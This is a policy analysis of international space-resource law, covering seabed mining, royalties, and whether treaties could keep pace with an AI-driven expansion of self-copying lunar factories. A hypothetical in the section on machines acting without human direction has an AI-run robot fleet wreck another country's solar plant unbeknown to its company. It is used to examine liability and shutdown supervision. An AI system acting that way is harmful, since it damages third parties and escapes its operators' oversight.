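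The United States defends seabed mining with a legal argument similar to the one it makes for space resources. It is not a party to the Convention and regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. Its 1980 law disclaims sovereignty over the seabed, as its 2015 space law does for celestial bodies. Most other governments reply that the seabed's status as common heritage is now customary law, which also binds states outside the Convention. The United States can answer that it is not bound because it objected persistently, though it voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind.

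NOAA has reportedly received more than ten applications since the order. By 18 November 2026, it had found seven, from five companies, complete enough to process. The Metals Company wants to bring up between 3 million and 20 million tons of nodules a year for 20 years, according to Michigan Public (2026). *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), an analysis by the news site Mongabay republished by The Maritime Executive, found that American claims and applications in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated for mining there. Most of the applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority had issued its contracts over 25 years.

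Some of the areas overlap. The Metals Company is seeking American rights to seabed that its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold under contracts with the Authority. Two other applicants want parts of the sites that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise or developing countries. One of them has also applied for an area that another American applicant wants. NOAA can choose between two American companies, but it cannot force a Chinese or German contractor to give up its area.

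Other states condemned the American plan but did little to stop it. Carvalho said unilateral mining violates international law, and members reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in the Area. In July 2026 they could not agree whether to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for an opinion on the legal consequences. The same month the Council extended an exploration contract held by a subsidiary of The Metals Company, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported.

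The Authority tried to use its contracts as leverage. In January it asked 21 contractors whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations, including their duty to act within the Convention. All said no. The two subsidiaries of The Metals Company called the inquiry unlawful and asked the Chamber to suspend it. The case is continuing, but on 18 July the Chamber told the Authority to explain its procedure to the subsidiaries, and ordered both sides to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse.

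By mid-November 2026 NOAA had issued no new exploration licence and no mining permit. In May it certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, an intermediate step that conservation groups challenged in court in September. The company expects a decision by mid-December on its combined application to explore and mine (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). If NOAA approves the application, the first commercial mine in the Area could open outside the common-heritage regime.

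The US government also sold seabed exploration leases off American Samoa in November. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The Authority has no jurisdiction over those leases because they are in American waters.

### A royalty on an invented lunar mine

The Authority's members have not yet agreed on a royalty. In 2022 some delegations favoured a two-stage charge on the value of the metal, while others wanted to keep all options open, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Briefing Note* (2022). Bombaka and Tippet, whose study Greenpeace commissioned, use a financial model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Authority. With six mines working, the Authority would take about 2 per cent of revenue in the early years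 and 6 per cent later, and contractors would keep the rest.

Suppose a lunar mine sells $1 billion of water and propellant a year and pays at these rates. Suppose also that the Authority's 172 members share the money equally, and that a lunar authority costs as much to run as the seabed one, about $13.2 million a year.

| | Early years (2%) | Later years (6%) | Hague building blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
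| Compulsory payment per year | $20 million | $60 million | None |
| Equal share per member | $116,000 | $349,000 | None |
| Equal share after running costs | $39,000 | $272,000 | None |

These are small sums for a government. Equal shares are also unlikely. Under a formula proposed to the Authority in 2025, Brazil would receive about fifty times as much as the average Pacific island state. Royalties must first pay for the Authority's administration, then the Enterprise, then help for countries whose land-based mines lose business. Members would receive only the remainder.

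The royalty could still be heavy for the company, because it applies to revenue rather than profit, and the company would owe it even if the mine lost money. If the mine had revenue of $1 billion and a profit of $100 million before the royalty, the 2 per cent rate would take a fifth of that profit and the 6 per cent rate three-fifths.

Under the Hague group's voluntary scheme, the company might instead train forty engineers from developing countries at $50,000 each. That would cost $2 million, a tenth of the early royalty, and a country that got a place might gain more from it than from a $39,000 payment. The Hague group's preference for training over payments is reasonable for a single mine in its first years.

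If lunar sales grew to $1 trillion a year, a 6 per cent royalty would bring each member about $349 million before running costs, without any new negotiation, while the Hague building blocks would still require no payment. Poorer countries therefore gain most from a compulsory rate if states agree on it early, when it costs the companies little.

### How far the comparison carries to space

The seabed record is good evidence that states may need far longer to negotiate mining rules than they expect, even with a permanent institution, a budget and a legal deadline. The parties to the Moon Agreement would start their talks with none of these. The American applications also show that one capable state outside a regime can threaten it, even when almost every other state belongs.

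The seabed talks are weaker evidence of how long agreement would take in space, because much of the delay at sea comes from environmental concerns. Up to a third of deep-sea life in the nodule fields depends on the nodules in some way, but nobody has found life on the Moon. Lunar ice also would not compete with metal mines in Chile or Zambia. Two groups of states that slow the seabed talks, those protecting marine life and those protecting mines on land, would therefore have less to defend in space.

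Space also has fewer capable actors than the seabed. Twenty-one contractors hold contracts with the Authority to explore the seabed, while only five countries have landed a working spacecraft on the Moon. The United States and China could settle many questions between themselves, which might make agreement on rules easier. But if either refused to join, the rules would not cover a large part of the industry, whereas the Authority can still govern most seabed contractors without the United States.

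Seabed mines also depend more on other states than lunar mines might. A mining ship needs ports and crews, and its owner must sell the metal on land. The ship that The Metals Company has used belongs to Allseas, a firm based in Switzerland, which is a party to the Convention. Party states could refuse to let their companies take part or to recognise the miner's title to the nodules. An American company that mined lunar ice and sold fuel to American spacecraft might never need anything from a party to a lunar regime.

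Lunar operations would be easier to observe than seabed mining in some ways. Governments can track launches, and orbiting cameras can photograph equipment less than a metre across on the sunlit surface. A Korean spacecraft has carried a camera sensitive enough to see into permanently shadowed craters. At sea, satellites can follow the mining ship but can't see the machines on the bottom, under several kilometres of water. Mining on distant asteroids would be harder to observe than either.

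But seeing a mine does not establish how much its operator owes. Seabed metals have world market prices, and inspectors can weigh a cargo when it comes ashore. Lunar water might go straight from a company's plant into its own rockets, without a sale to set an independent price. A royalty on value would then require access to the company's production records and a rule for pricing water on the Moon. States could avoid pricing the water by charging a fixed amount per tonne, but they would still need someone to measure production.

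## Whether the rules would cover a rapid expansion driven by AI

To collect a royalty, states must know what to measure, and they must agree on the rate before the industry becomes too large to bring under new rules. Both would be harder in the rapid expansion some researchers describe, in which AI and robots would design, build and run space industry, which would then double in size every few months or years. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double.

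### Robots that build robots

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that AI systems have begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If AI could do all human intellectual work, it could improve itself and design better machines and factories.

Physical work would speed up later. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to begin by directing human workers. They estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple a firm's output, and office workers who moved to manual jobs could double the workforce. They think these changes together would raise physical output about tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

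Robots could remove that limit once they could do every job in a factory, including making more robots. A group of factories would need to be able to make all the parts between them, but no single robot would need to copy itself. The number of robots in the world's factories most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with plenty of AI and today's physical technology, a doubling might take about a year. Binder estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

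The pace could then increase, because factories get cheaper to build as their makers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. The same pattern would give an infinite number after six years, so physical limits must eventually slow the growth. Davidson and Hadshar think the maximum growth rate could be very high, with tiny machines that double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies can.

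### From the Earth to the Moon

These estimates are about industry on Earth, but they matter for space because the Earth would eventually run short of room and energy. Davidson and Hadshar believe world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or ten to thirteen doublings. Further growth would have to draw on sunlight that misses the Earth.

On the Moon, robots could dig up soil, extract silicon and metals from it, and use them to make solar panels and more diggers. The panels would power further digging. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond the Earth as one of the problems that governments should prepare for. Forethought published both this paper and Davidson and Hadshar's work.

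Companies may expand into space before the Earth is full, because AI needs a lot of electricity and the Sun shines almost constantly in some orbits. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators to approve up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, and its founder, Elon Musk, wrote soon afterwards that factories on the Moon could build more satellites from lunar material. Other firms want to send solar power from space to Earth. Space Frontier Foundation's *Space Solar Power Gains Ground Across Energy, Defense, and Data Markets* (2026), a bulletin from a group that promotes the technology, reports that Virtus Solis, Overview Energy and Reach Power described plans for early demonstrations that April. All these projects would begin with hardware launched from Earth, so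 they show demand for sunlight in space but not that factories there can copy themselves.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. They guess that material shortages will not hold industry back, because in the past people have found substitutes, used less or mined more. But past economies had decades to adjust, so that record does not show that miners and engineers could keep up with an industry that doubled every year.

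Their other reply to the problem of shortages is that robots could in principle be made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as human bodies are. This works less well on the Moon, where the soil has plenty of oxygen bound up in minerals but very little carbon or nitrogen.

A lunar factory would probably also need computer chips from Earth. If imported parts made up 5 per cent of its mass, a 1,000-tonne factory would need 50 tonnes of imports to double. After ten doublings, it would need about 51,000 tonnes to double again. The rocket industry would have to grow as fast as the lunar one, or the factory would have to start making its own chips.

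Travel time also limits how fast a space industry can grow. A spacecraft reaches the Moon in a few days, but Japan's first Hayabusa probe took more than two years to reach its asteroid. An industry that spreads from asteroid to asteroid cannot double every six months if each new factory spends two years in transit.

The evidence from 2026 is therefore much stronger for the first step, automated research, than for self-copying factories on the Moon. It is easier to believe that such factories could double every three years than every year, and doubling every six months would require technology nobody has yet built. Even doubling every three years would be far faster than the growth negotiators have had in mind when writing rules for space.

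### Sunlight

Large-scale solar power could fall outside most of the proposed rules. In the Hague building blocks that Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted to the UN, solar energy counts as a space resource only when an operator collects it from "unique and scarce locations". Sunlight collected on a ridge near the Moon's south pole would qualify, but sunlight collected by a million panels orbiting the Sun probably would not at first. If the panels filled the best orbits, other countries could argue that those orbits had become scarce. The building blocks do not name anyone to decide when that has happened.

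The UN draft of July 2025 could leave out even more. Freeland and Ahmed put in brackets a phrase that would exclude "solar energy or other resources not of a physical nature", with no exception for scarce places. If states kept the phrase, sunlight on a polar ridge would not be a space resource either, although operators are more likely to compete for it than for sunlight in open space. Deleting the phrase would not clearly bring sunlight in, because the definition would still refer to resources that someone can extract or recover. Russia's proposal to count energy as a resource would include sunlight. Delegations were still negotiating the text in September 2026, as Ünüvar notes.

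The Moon Agreement does not define "natural resources". It applies to every celestial body in the solar system except the Earth, so a lawyer could argue that it covers the Sun, and that sunlight is one of the Sun's natural resources. But the Agreement bars ownership only of resources "in place", and light that reaches a solar panel has already left the Sun. For their future regime to cover solar energy, the parties would need to say so expressly.

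This gap matters less while companies need to mine the material for their panels, because all three texts cover mining. A government could limit the growth of solar power by limiting the supply of silicon and metal. Sharing the benefits would be harder, because the Hague group's definition of "utilization" covers only the raw material. If a company made lunar silicon into panels and sold computing power, the duty to share benefits would apply to the silicon but not the computing, which might earn thousands of times as much.

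The Outer Space Treaty would still apply to a company's solar panels in space. The company's government would have to supervise the company and show due regard for other countries' interests, but it would not have to pay those countries or leave them a share of the sunlight.

### Taking a whole body apart

A growing industry might use up small asteroids one after another. Of the three texts, the Moon Agreement has the strictest rule on this. Under Article 7, parties must prevent "the disruption of the existing balance" of a celestial body's environment. Grinding an asteroid to powder would disrupt its environment. But the drafters also expected parties to exploit natural resources, so they cannot have meant to forbid every change. The future regime would have to settle how much a company may remove.

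The Hague group proposed protection for natural, cultural and scientific sites that states had designated and endorsed internationally. States could designate a whole asteroid, but an asteroid they had not designated would have little protection. An operator would still have to avoid harmful contamination and debris there, but that duty would not require it to leave any part of the asteroid in place.

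In the July 2025 draft, Freeland and Ahmed included a duty to preserve the outer space environment, "including the Moon and other celestial bodies", for future generations. This duty, unlike the separate clause against destroying a celestial body, is in the part of the draft on which the working group seemed to have a general understanding. The same part calls for free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which means little if a body no longer exists. These general duties would give a government good grounds to object if a company started to dismantle a large asteroid such as Ceres, but weak grounds to protect a ten-metre rock, because there are so many others.

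### Machines made in space

Suppose a company lands ten robots on the Moon and they build a thousand more from lunar metal. Space law mostly deals with objects that people launch. The Hague definition of a "space object" covers only objects launched from Earth, so it would include the first ten robots but not the other thousand. Those would be "space-made products", the Hague group's category for things made at least partly from space resources.

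The company's government would have jurisdiction over the thousand robots while they worked in the company's mining operations. The building blocks would apply the existing liability rules to damage from mining, whichever robot caused it. But the duty to register space objects would cover only the ten robots that came from Earth. Other governments could find the original landing in the register, but not the hundredfold growth of the fleet. They might learn of the growth through the separate duty to publish information on mining activities.

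The building blocks define mining to include building and running the equipment for it. A robot that made another digger would therefore come under the rules, but one that made a computing satellite from refined metal probably would not. The UN draft is less clear. One bracketed word would limit the rules to activities whose "primary" purpose is finding and using space resources, so the owner of a factory that mined its own metal could argue that its main business was computing. Another proposed version extends to the use of products made from space resources, which would cover the factory much better.

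The Moon Agreement has a simpler rule here. Article 12 gives each party jurisdiction over its own vehicles and equipment on the Moon, whether or not they came from Earth. The Agreement's limit on station size is less useful, because Article 9 allows a station the area it needs, and a station that keeps copying itself needs more every year.

None of the texts expressly requires a new licence when machines build copies of themselves. A government could approve ten robots and treat all their copies as part of the same project. It could instead set a maximum number in the licence, which seems more sensible because the copies would never pass through a launch site where officials could stop them.

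### Beyond the solar system

The Hague framework and the Moon Agreement apply only within the solar system. The UN draft, like the Outer Space Treaty, applies to "outer space" without that limit. Supervising a probe beyond the solar system would still be nearly impossible. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a government would wait more than eight years for a reply from a probe there. It could control the project only before the probe left, when the Outer Space Treaty and the government's own licensing law would apply.

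| | Moon Agreement | Hague building blocks | UN draft, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels in open space | Unclear | Excluded unless the location is scarce | Excluded if the bracketed phrase stays |
| Using up a whole asteroid | Restricted, but no exact limit | Little restriction unless the site is listed | General duty to preserve; explicit ban still disputed |
| Robots built in space | Covered as a party's equipment | Covered while they take part in mining | Depends on the final definition of mining |
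| Work around another star | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### How far industry grows during a negotiation

An industry that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a negotiation of L years. The UN working group dates from June 2021, according to the space law writer Salmeri, and hopes to finish in 2027, so L is about six years. The Moon Agreement entered into force about four and a half years after the General Assembly adopted it.

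| Doubling time | Growth in 6 years | Growth in 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 64 times | 23 times |
| 6 months | 4,096 times | 512 times |

Suppose a plant on a lunar ridge covers one hectare when the talks start. If it doubles in size every three years, it covers four hectares by the end of the talks, and governments can still bargain over the rest of the ridge. If it doubles every year, it covers 64 hectares. If it doubles every six months, it would need about 4,100 hectares, far more than the ridge has, so it would fill the ridge long before the talks ended.

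The table uses a constant doubling time. If the doubling time shrank as Davidson and Hadshar expect, growth would at first be slower than the table shows for the later technology, and then much faster. Growth could also differ between countries. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow all the others. If two countries' space industries started at the same size, and one doubled every year while the other doubled every three years, the first would be sixteen times as large as the second after six years. A compromise that looked fair when the talks opened might not interest the faster-growing country by the end.

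### A duty that starts late

The parties to the Moon Agreement promised to set up their regime when mining was about to become feasible. This works if the first successful test comes many years before large-scale mining, as NASA expected in 1980. In a rapid expansion, that interval could be very short. A lunar metal plant that a government regards as an experiment in January might double twice by December.

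If the parties took six years to negotiate a regime and another four and a half to bring it into force, an industry that doubled every three years would be 11 times larger by then, and one that doubled every year would be about 1,450 times larger. Leigh Ratiner warned in 1979 and 1980 that investors would hold back because the rules would come too late for them. In a rapid expansion driven by AI, investors would go ahead without waiting for the rules, and the delay would instead hurt everyone else.

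These factors can mislead, though, because 1,450 times something small may still be small. A self-copying factory that began with 100 tonnes of equipment would weigh about 145,000 tonnes after ten and a half years of annual doubling. That is more than 300 times the mass of the International Space Station, but tiny compared with the Moon. The factory would need almost twenty years to reach the mass of the 500-metre asteroid Bennu. So if states began talks when the first such factory worked, they could still have time to make rules for most of the solar system's material.

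They would have much less time for the polar ridges and craters, which a modest industry could fill. They would also have less time if expansion on Earth came first. A country whose factories had already grown a thousandfold could send up a million tonnes of equipment instead of a hundred, and skip the first thirteen doublings in space.

A better trigger for the duty would be an early event that states could observe, such as the first robot factory in space to make most of its own parts. The two-year forecast in the American proposal of 1972 is clearer than "feasible", but an industry that doubled every six months would grow sixteenfold over those two years.

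### Step-by-step rules in a fast industry

Adaptive governance would also struggle to keep up. If the number of machines doubled every year, only one in 64 would be as old as the talks by the end of a six-year negotiation. If engineers kept improving their designs, diplomats would have written rules for machines that now made up a tiny share of the total.

Rapid expansion would also help operators learn faster. They now wait years between landings, but could then measure the dust from hundreds of landings in a month, and AI could analyse the results and model safe distances. Technical rules might therefore improve faster than they do today, but getting governments to agree on them would be difficult.

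COPUOS has very little meeting time to deal with a rapid expansion. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) shows that the April 2026 session had twelve plenary meetings over six working days. Delegates could speak for up to four minutes in the general debate and three on other subjects. The seven informal meetings on space resources, including those held before and after the session, had eight hours in total. If industry doubled every six months, it would quadruple between one annual session and the next.

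Longer sessions would help only if states could agree. The Secure World Foundation reported that, at the June 2026 meeting of COPUOS, the working group on the long-term sustainability of space activities failed to reach consensus on all parts of its draft work plan. Adaptive governance needs a body that can change rules quickly, but a single member can block COPUOS decisions, including those about its own timetable.

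States could keep the step-by-step approach and tie reviews to growth instead of to the calendar. If they reviewed the rules each time the industry quadrupled, reviews would come every six years if the industry doubled every three years, every two years if it doubled every year, and every year if it doubled every six months. The July 2025 draft does not link its optional reviews to growth.

### Agreeing on principles beforehand

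One reply is that states do not have to wait. The UN group could finish in 2027, before any commercial mine opens on the Moon, and its six years of work would then have done no harm. Forethought also argues for preparing early, because once AI speeds up change there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

The history of the Outer Space Treaty supports this reply. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, and the treaty was in force by October 1967. That is fast enough to matter, because an industry that doubled every year would grow to only about two and a half times its original size in sixteen months. Negotiators moved quickly partly because the General Assembly had already adopted a declaration of principles in 1963. Principles adopted in 2027 could serve a later treaty on resources in the same way, if the main space powers wanted one.

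Principles can also shape national laws without a treaty, but Hasan Abbas told the Open Lunar Foundation that "it takes a while". There might be ten years for principles to become guidelines and then licence conditions if a rapid expansion began in the late 2030s, but hardly any time if it began in 2029.

Early agreement helps only if states agree on the right things, and they can easily leave something out. Reynolds and colleagues cite the law of the sea, where the seabed regime covered minerals but not living organisms that were still unknown. States did not adopt an agreement to fill that gap until 2023. Sunlight could be left out in a similar way, because it seems too plentiful to need rules today and a narrow definition makes the principles easier to finish.

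The July 2025 draft would put some useful duties in place before an expansion, including authorisation, supervision and consultation. These can apply to an industry of any size, though officials might struggle to review thousands of new sites a year. The draft sets no limit on how much of a site one operator may use, which is the kind of rule that would be hardest to add during a boom.

States could write such rules now in a form that does not depend on the speed of growth. For example, they could limit each operator to a fifth of the sunlit ground on a lunar ridge without knowing whether the ridge will hold ten robots or ten million. A fixed safety distance around every machine would stop working as numbers grew, because a large enough fleet could use it to close the whole ridge.

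## Whether the leading states and companies could be held to the rules

A limit on how much of a lunar ridge one operator may use would work only if the first operator to arrive obeyed it, and that operator would have the most to gain from ignoring it. None of the three attempts at shared rules provides a court that could order that operator to stop. The Outer Space Treaty binds every major space power, but it does not provide such a court either.

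### The texts compared

| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | Hague building blocks | UN draft principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 118 states, and companies through national law | 17 states, and companies through national law | Nobody, unless states adopt the blocks | Nobody |
| What act creates a duty? | Joining, then carrying out or licensing an activity | The same; the duty to set up a regime begins when mining is about to become feasible | Writing a block into a treaty or national law | Writing a principle into a national law or licence |
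| Who would notice a breach? | Other states, through reports, observation and reciprocal visits | Any party, through reports and visits | Users of the proposed registry | Other states, through published information |
| What follows from a breach? | Consultations, and compensation for some damage | Compulsory consultations, then help from the UN Secretary-General | Consultations or voluntary arbitration | Criticism |
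| How quickly can a state leave? | One year after giving notice | One year after giving notice | At once, unless a treaty includes the blocks | At once |

To withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty, a state only has to give written notice (United Nations, 2002). It needs no reason and faces no penalty. No state has left yet, but Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement under an almost identical withdrawal clause.

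A state that withdrew from a treaty would still be responsible for earlier breaches, and customary law might still forbid it to claim territory. But in *Governing Outer Space*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sandler (2025) doubts that major powers would accept a customary rule as binding if it conflicted with their strategic or commercial interests.

A state that withdrew from the treaty would also lose protections, except where another treaty or custom provided them. Parties owe many of the treaty's duties only to one another, including due regard for each other's interests and compensation for damage. The leading state would probably have the most equipment in space and therefore the most to lose, but only if its rivals could get close enough to damage it.

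Inspection under the Outer Space Treaty becomes less useful as one state pulls ahead. Article XII opens stations on the Moon to other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". A state without a station has nothing to open in return, so the only state with a station could argue that no other state was entitled to visit. The Moon Agreement has no such condition, and it lets a party ask another party or the UN for help with an inspection. Inspectors would still need a way to get there, and the leading space powers have not joined the agreement.

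Most governments would have to rely on shared records instead. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Ledger* (2026) describes a proposed international platform for information on lunar objects and activities. The foundation has held more than 200 structured conversations about it since 2022, with governments, companies, insurers and others. Such a platform would help cooperative operators avoid each other, but an operator breaking the rules could leave things out unless governments made entries compulsory and checked them.

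Other states also need to agree on what counts as a breach, but they have not agreed on what "appropriation" means. Sandler proposes regular conferences of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty, which could agree on definitions without formally amending it, so that not every state would have to ratify a new text. But the leading state would have to accept the definition, and it would be more likely to do so before it knew it would lead.

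### Machines that act without human direction

Suppose an AI system runs a company's fleet of mining robots on the Moon, and the robots drive into the next crater and wreck another country's solar plant. Nobody at the company chose the route or knew about it.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, whether or not a person made each decision. A company's mining robots are not a legal entity, but the mining is still the company's activity, so its government could not escape responsibility by blaming the software. Otherwise any state could avoid its duties by automating its space programme.

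It is less clear how a government would provide the "continuing supervision" that Article VI also requires. Officials could not approve every decision of a robot fleet that made thousands an hour, but they could require the company to keep records, confine the robots to a defined area and retain the ability to shut them down. A government that licensed robots nobody could shut down would arguably breach the article even before the robots caused any damage.

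Compensation depends on a different test, set by Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. States that launch an object, or arrange or host its launch, are liable for the damage that it or its parts cause. This covers robots sent from Earth, but perhaps not the robots they build from lunar metal. The owner of the solar plant could argue that those robots are covered too, because Article VIII's rule on the ownership of launched objects includes objects "constructed on a celestial body". But the drafters probably meant stations that crews would assemble from parts brought from Earth.

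The Liability Convention of 1972 also makes it hard to claim compensation for damage in space, because the victim must show that the launching state, or persons for whom it is responsible, were at fault. If a robot caused the damage, the victim would have to show fault in how people designed, tested or supervised it, since a robot is not a person. Sandler considers fault essentially impossible to prove even in collisions with debris, because states have no agreed standard of care in space.

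A launching state remains liable for an object it launched even if the company that owns the object sells it or moves abroad. Liability for robots built by other robots could be harder to assign. If a company went bankrupt while its robots kept building more, several governments might deny that they were responsible for supervising the new ones. In Article 14 of the Moon Agreement, the parties recognise that more extensive activity may require detailed rules on liability, but they leave those rules to a later conference.

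Lawyers have not settled supervision or the attribution of responsibility and liability even for ordinary satellites. IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium* (2026) lists these among the important questions that the growing number of satellites raises.

### Non-appropriation since 1967

No state has claimed territory on a celestial body since the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature. After American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, Congress declared that such flags were a gesture of national pride and not a claim of sovereignty. The closest any state came to a breach was in 1976, when equatorial countries including Colombia and Indonesia claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that this orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, was a natural resource and not part of outer space. Other countries rejected the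 claim and kept using the orbit.

States still defend the principle. In 2025, the Dominican Republic insisted that states must uphold and respect it, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*. Sandler describes the space treaties as the only rules that spacefaring nations "universally and consistently observe".

Some of the treaty's other articles have been less effective. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a missile test without first consulting other countries, although it had good reason to expect that the debris would endanger their satellites. Other governments protested, but China faced no penalty. The European Space Agency still lists fragments of that satellite among the objects that came worryingly close to spacecraft in 2025.

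The ban on territorial claims has survived partly because states have had little to gain by breaking it. Nobody could have made money from lunar land, and a claim by either superpower would have provoked the other. Between 1969 and 1972 the United States was the only country able to land people on the Moon, but it claimed no territory. This is some evidence that a leading state can show restraint, though the United States gave up very little. China, by contrast, went ahead with a weapon test when it wanted one.

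When American companies became interested in mining, the United States kept Article II but relied on an interpretation that allowed them to own what they extracted. A future leader with much to gain would probably do something similar, since it is easier to argue that a vague rule permits an activity than to admit breaking it.

### Compliance with the debris guidelines

Space debris guidelines provide better evidence on non-binding rules, because the European Space Agency (ESA) tracks how well operators follow them. In 2002 a committee of space agencies published guidelines under which a satellite or used rocket stage should leave the busy low orbits around the Earth within 25 years of finishing its work.

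ESA (2026) reports high compliance among small satellites. Of the satellites under a tonne that have finished their missions in low orbits since 2020, between 86 and 99 per cent were in orbits that met the time limit naturally. Their operators did not have to do anything, because traces of air slow an object in a very low orbit until it falls. Among heavier satellites, only 57 per cent were set to come down in time.

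The record is much less consistent for objects that would stay in orbit too long unless their operators moved them. The ranges below show how much results have varied over roughly the past decade, though performance has generally improved.

| Objects that need to be moved | Operator tried | Met the 25-year limit | Met a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbits | 20–85% | 5–85% | 5–65% |
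| Rocket stages in low orbits | 50–95% | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| Satellites near geostationary orbit | 85–100% | 70–90% successfully cleared the area | Does not apply |

ESA has to estimate from tracking data when a mission ended and how long the object will stay in orbit, but the figures still show clearly that compliance is highest where it takes little effort or benefits the operator directly. Large constellations account for much of the improvement, and almost 90 per cent of their satellites work in orbits that meet the 25-year limit naturally. A company with thousands of satellites at similar heights also has a strong interest in keeping dead ones out of the way. In geostationary orbit, operators need to free valuable positions for replacement satellites.

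Officials at several space agencies told Sandler that they were guided more by a "cost-benefit" assessment than by legal obligation when they applied COPUOS's voluntary 2019 guidelines on sustainability.

ESA considers current compliance insufficient to keep orbits usable in the long term. A common target is for 90 per cent of disposals to succeed, but ESA thinks the rate must soon approach 100 per cent. The remaining failures matter because one large dead satellite can break up into thousands of fragments. A lunar rule might have the same weakness, because if nine out of ten operators respected a limit on a crowded ridge, the tenth could still take most of the ground.

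Some authorities have turned the voluntary standard into a stricter, binding one. Advanced Television's *ESA* reports that the FCC, the American communications regulator, has cut the limit from 25 years to five for American operators. In 2023 the FCC fined the television company Dish Network $150,000 for leaving an old satellite well short of the disposal orbit it had promised to reach. The fine was trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but it showed that a regulator can use a national licence to hold a company to its promises.

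ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023, as part of a set of stricter rules. According to ESA's *SDM compliance evolution*, 57 per cent of the missions to which it contributes were highly aligned with the new approach in reviews up to January 2026. This may be reasonable progress, since spacecraft take years to design, but it also shows that an organisation can need several years to meet its own rules.

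Compliance with space debris rules is weak evidence of how a leading state or company would behave if it could gain a great deal by breaking a rule. The biggest satellite companies comply fairly well, but mostly with a rule that suits them. By contrast, a lunar mining company that left a fifth of the best ice to its rivals would be giving up something it wanted.

### Why a leader might comply anyway

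National licences are the most direct way to make weak rules bind a company. Once a government copies a principle into a licence, a company that ignores it can face fines or lose permission to launch. Courts can reach the company's managers, offices and bank accounts on Earth, even though its robots may be on the Moon. ESA notes that the debris guidelines have already served as a basis for national legislation.

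Companies also want others to recognise what they own. In 2000 an American, Gregory Nemitz, claimed the asteroid Eros, and the next year he billed NASA $20 for parking a probe there. NASA refused to pay, and the American courts dismissed his lawsuit. A bank would not lend against such a claim. When NASA agreed in 2020 to buy lunar soil from private companies, the sellers included ispace of Japan and its subsidiary in Luxembourg. In such cross-border sales, the buyer needs to be confident that both countries will accept the seller's title. Sandler warns that without a stable legal basis for ownership, companies may miss out on investment.

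Shared rules also help rivals organise a response. If a company fenced off a whole crater, governments could object without agreed principles, but they might object to different things. With an agreed text, they could point to the same breach and refuse to buy the company's fuel, host its ground stations or recognise its title. They could do this even if the text was non-binding, since governments are usually free to choose their partners.

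These pressures work best for rules that help everyone avoid accidents. A mine owner who ignores a neighbour's landing schedule risks a crash that could destroy both operations. Rules that require the leading state or company to leave ice for others or pay them do not protect it from accidents, so it will comply only if it cares how other governments react.

### Why a leader might stop complying

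All this pressure works only if the leader needs something from others. The United States, China and Russia can already launch from their own territory. A company that uses lunar fuel in its own rockets does not need a foreign buyer to recognise its title to it, and does not need bank loans if it can pay for new factories from its profits. If AI did most of the work, the company would also need fewer foreign engineers.

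A company's own government might not want to restrain it. If lunar industry brought in tax revenue or gave the country an advantage over a rival, officials would be tempted to relax the company's licence. National law can also change faster than a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty. In the case of seabed mining, the United States changed its rules to speed up the licensing of mines outside the international regime about nine months after a presidential order.

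Sandler believes that international supervision would not fill this gap because no spacefaring nation would accept it. Even the International Telecommunication Union only coordinates satellites and does not authorise them.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the leader can do without others. A country may be well ahead in robots but still buy advanced chips, or the machines to make them, from abroad. Its suppliers would then have some influence over what it did in space, but they would lose it if AI helped the country make everything at home.

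### A lead that lasts one year

If one country developed self-copying factories a year before its rivals, and each country's space industry doubled every year once it had them, the leader would stay about twice as large as a rival that had started from the same size. That is a significant advantage, but not enough to make other countries irrelevant.

This leader would have good reasons to keep most of the rules. Its investors would expect a mine to operate for decades, so they would want rivals to keep respecting it. Its government would soon want other governments to control their own companies, which would be harder to demand if it had let its own company ignore its licence. A rival that had to tolerate a breach could also retaliate later.

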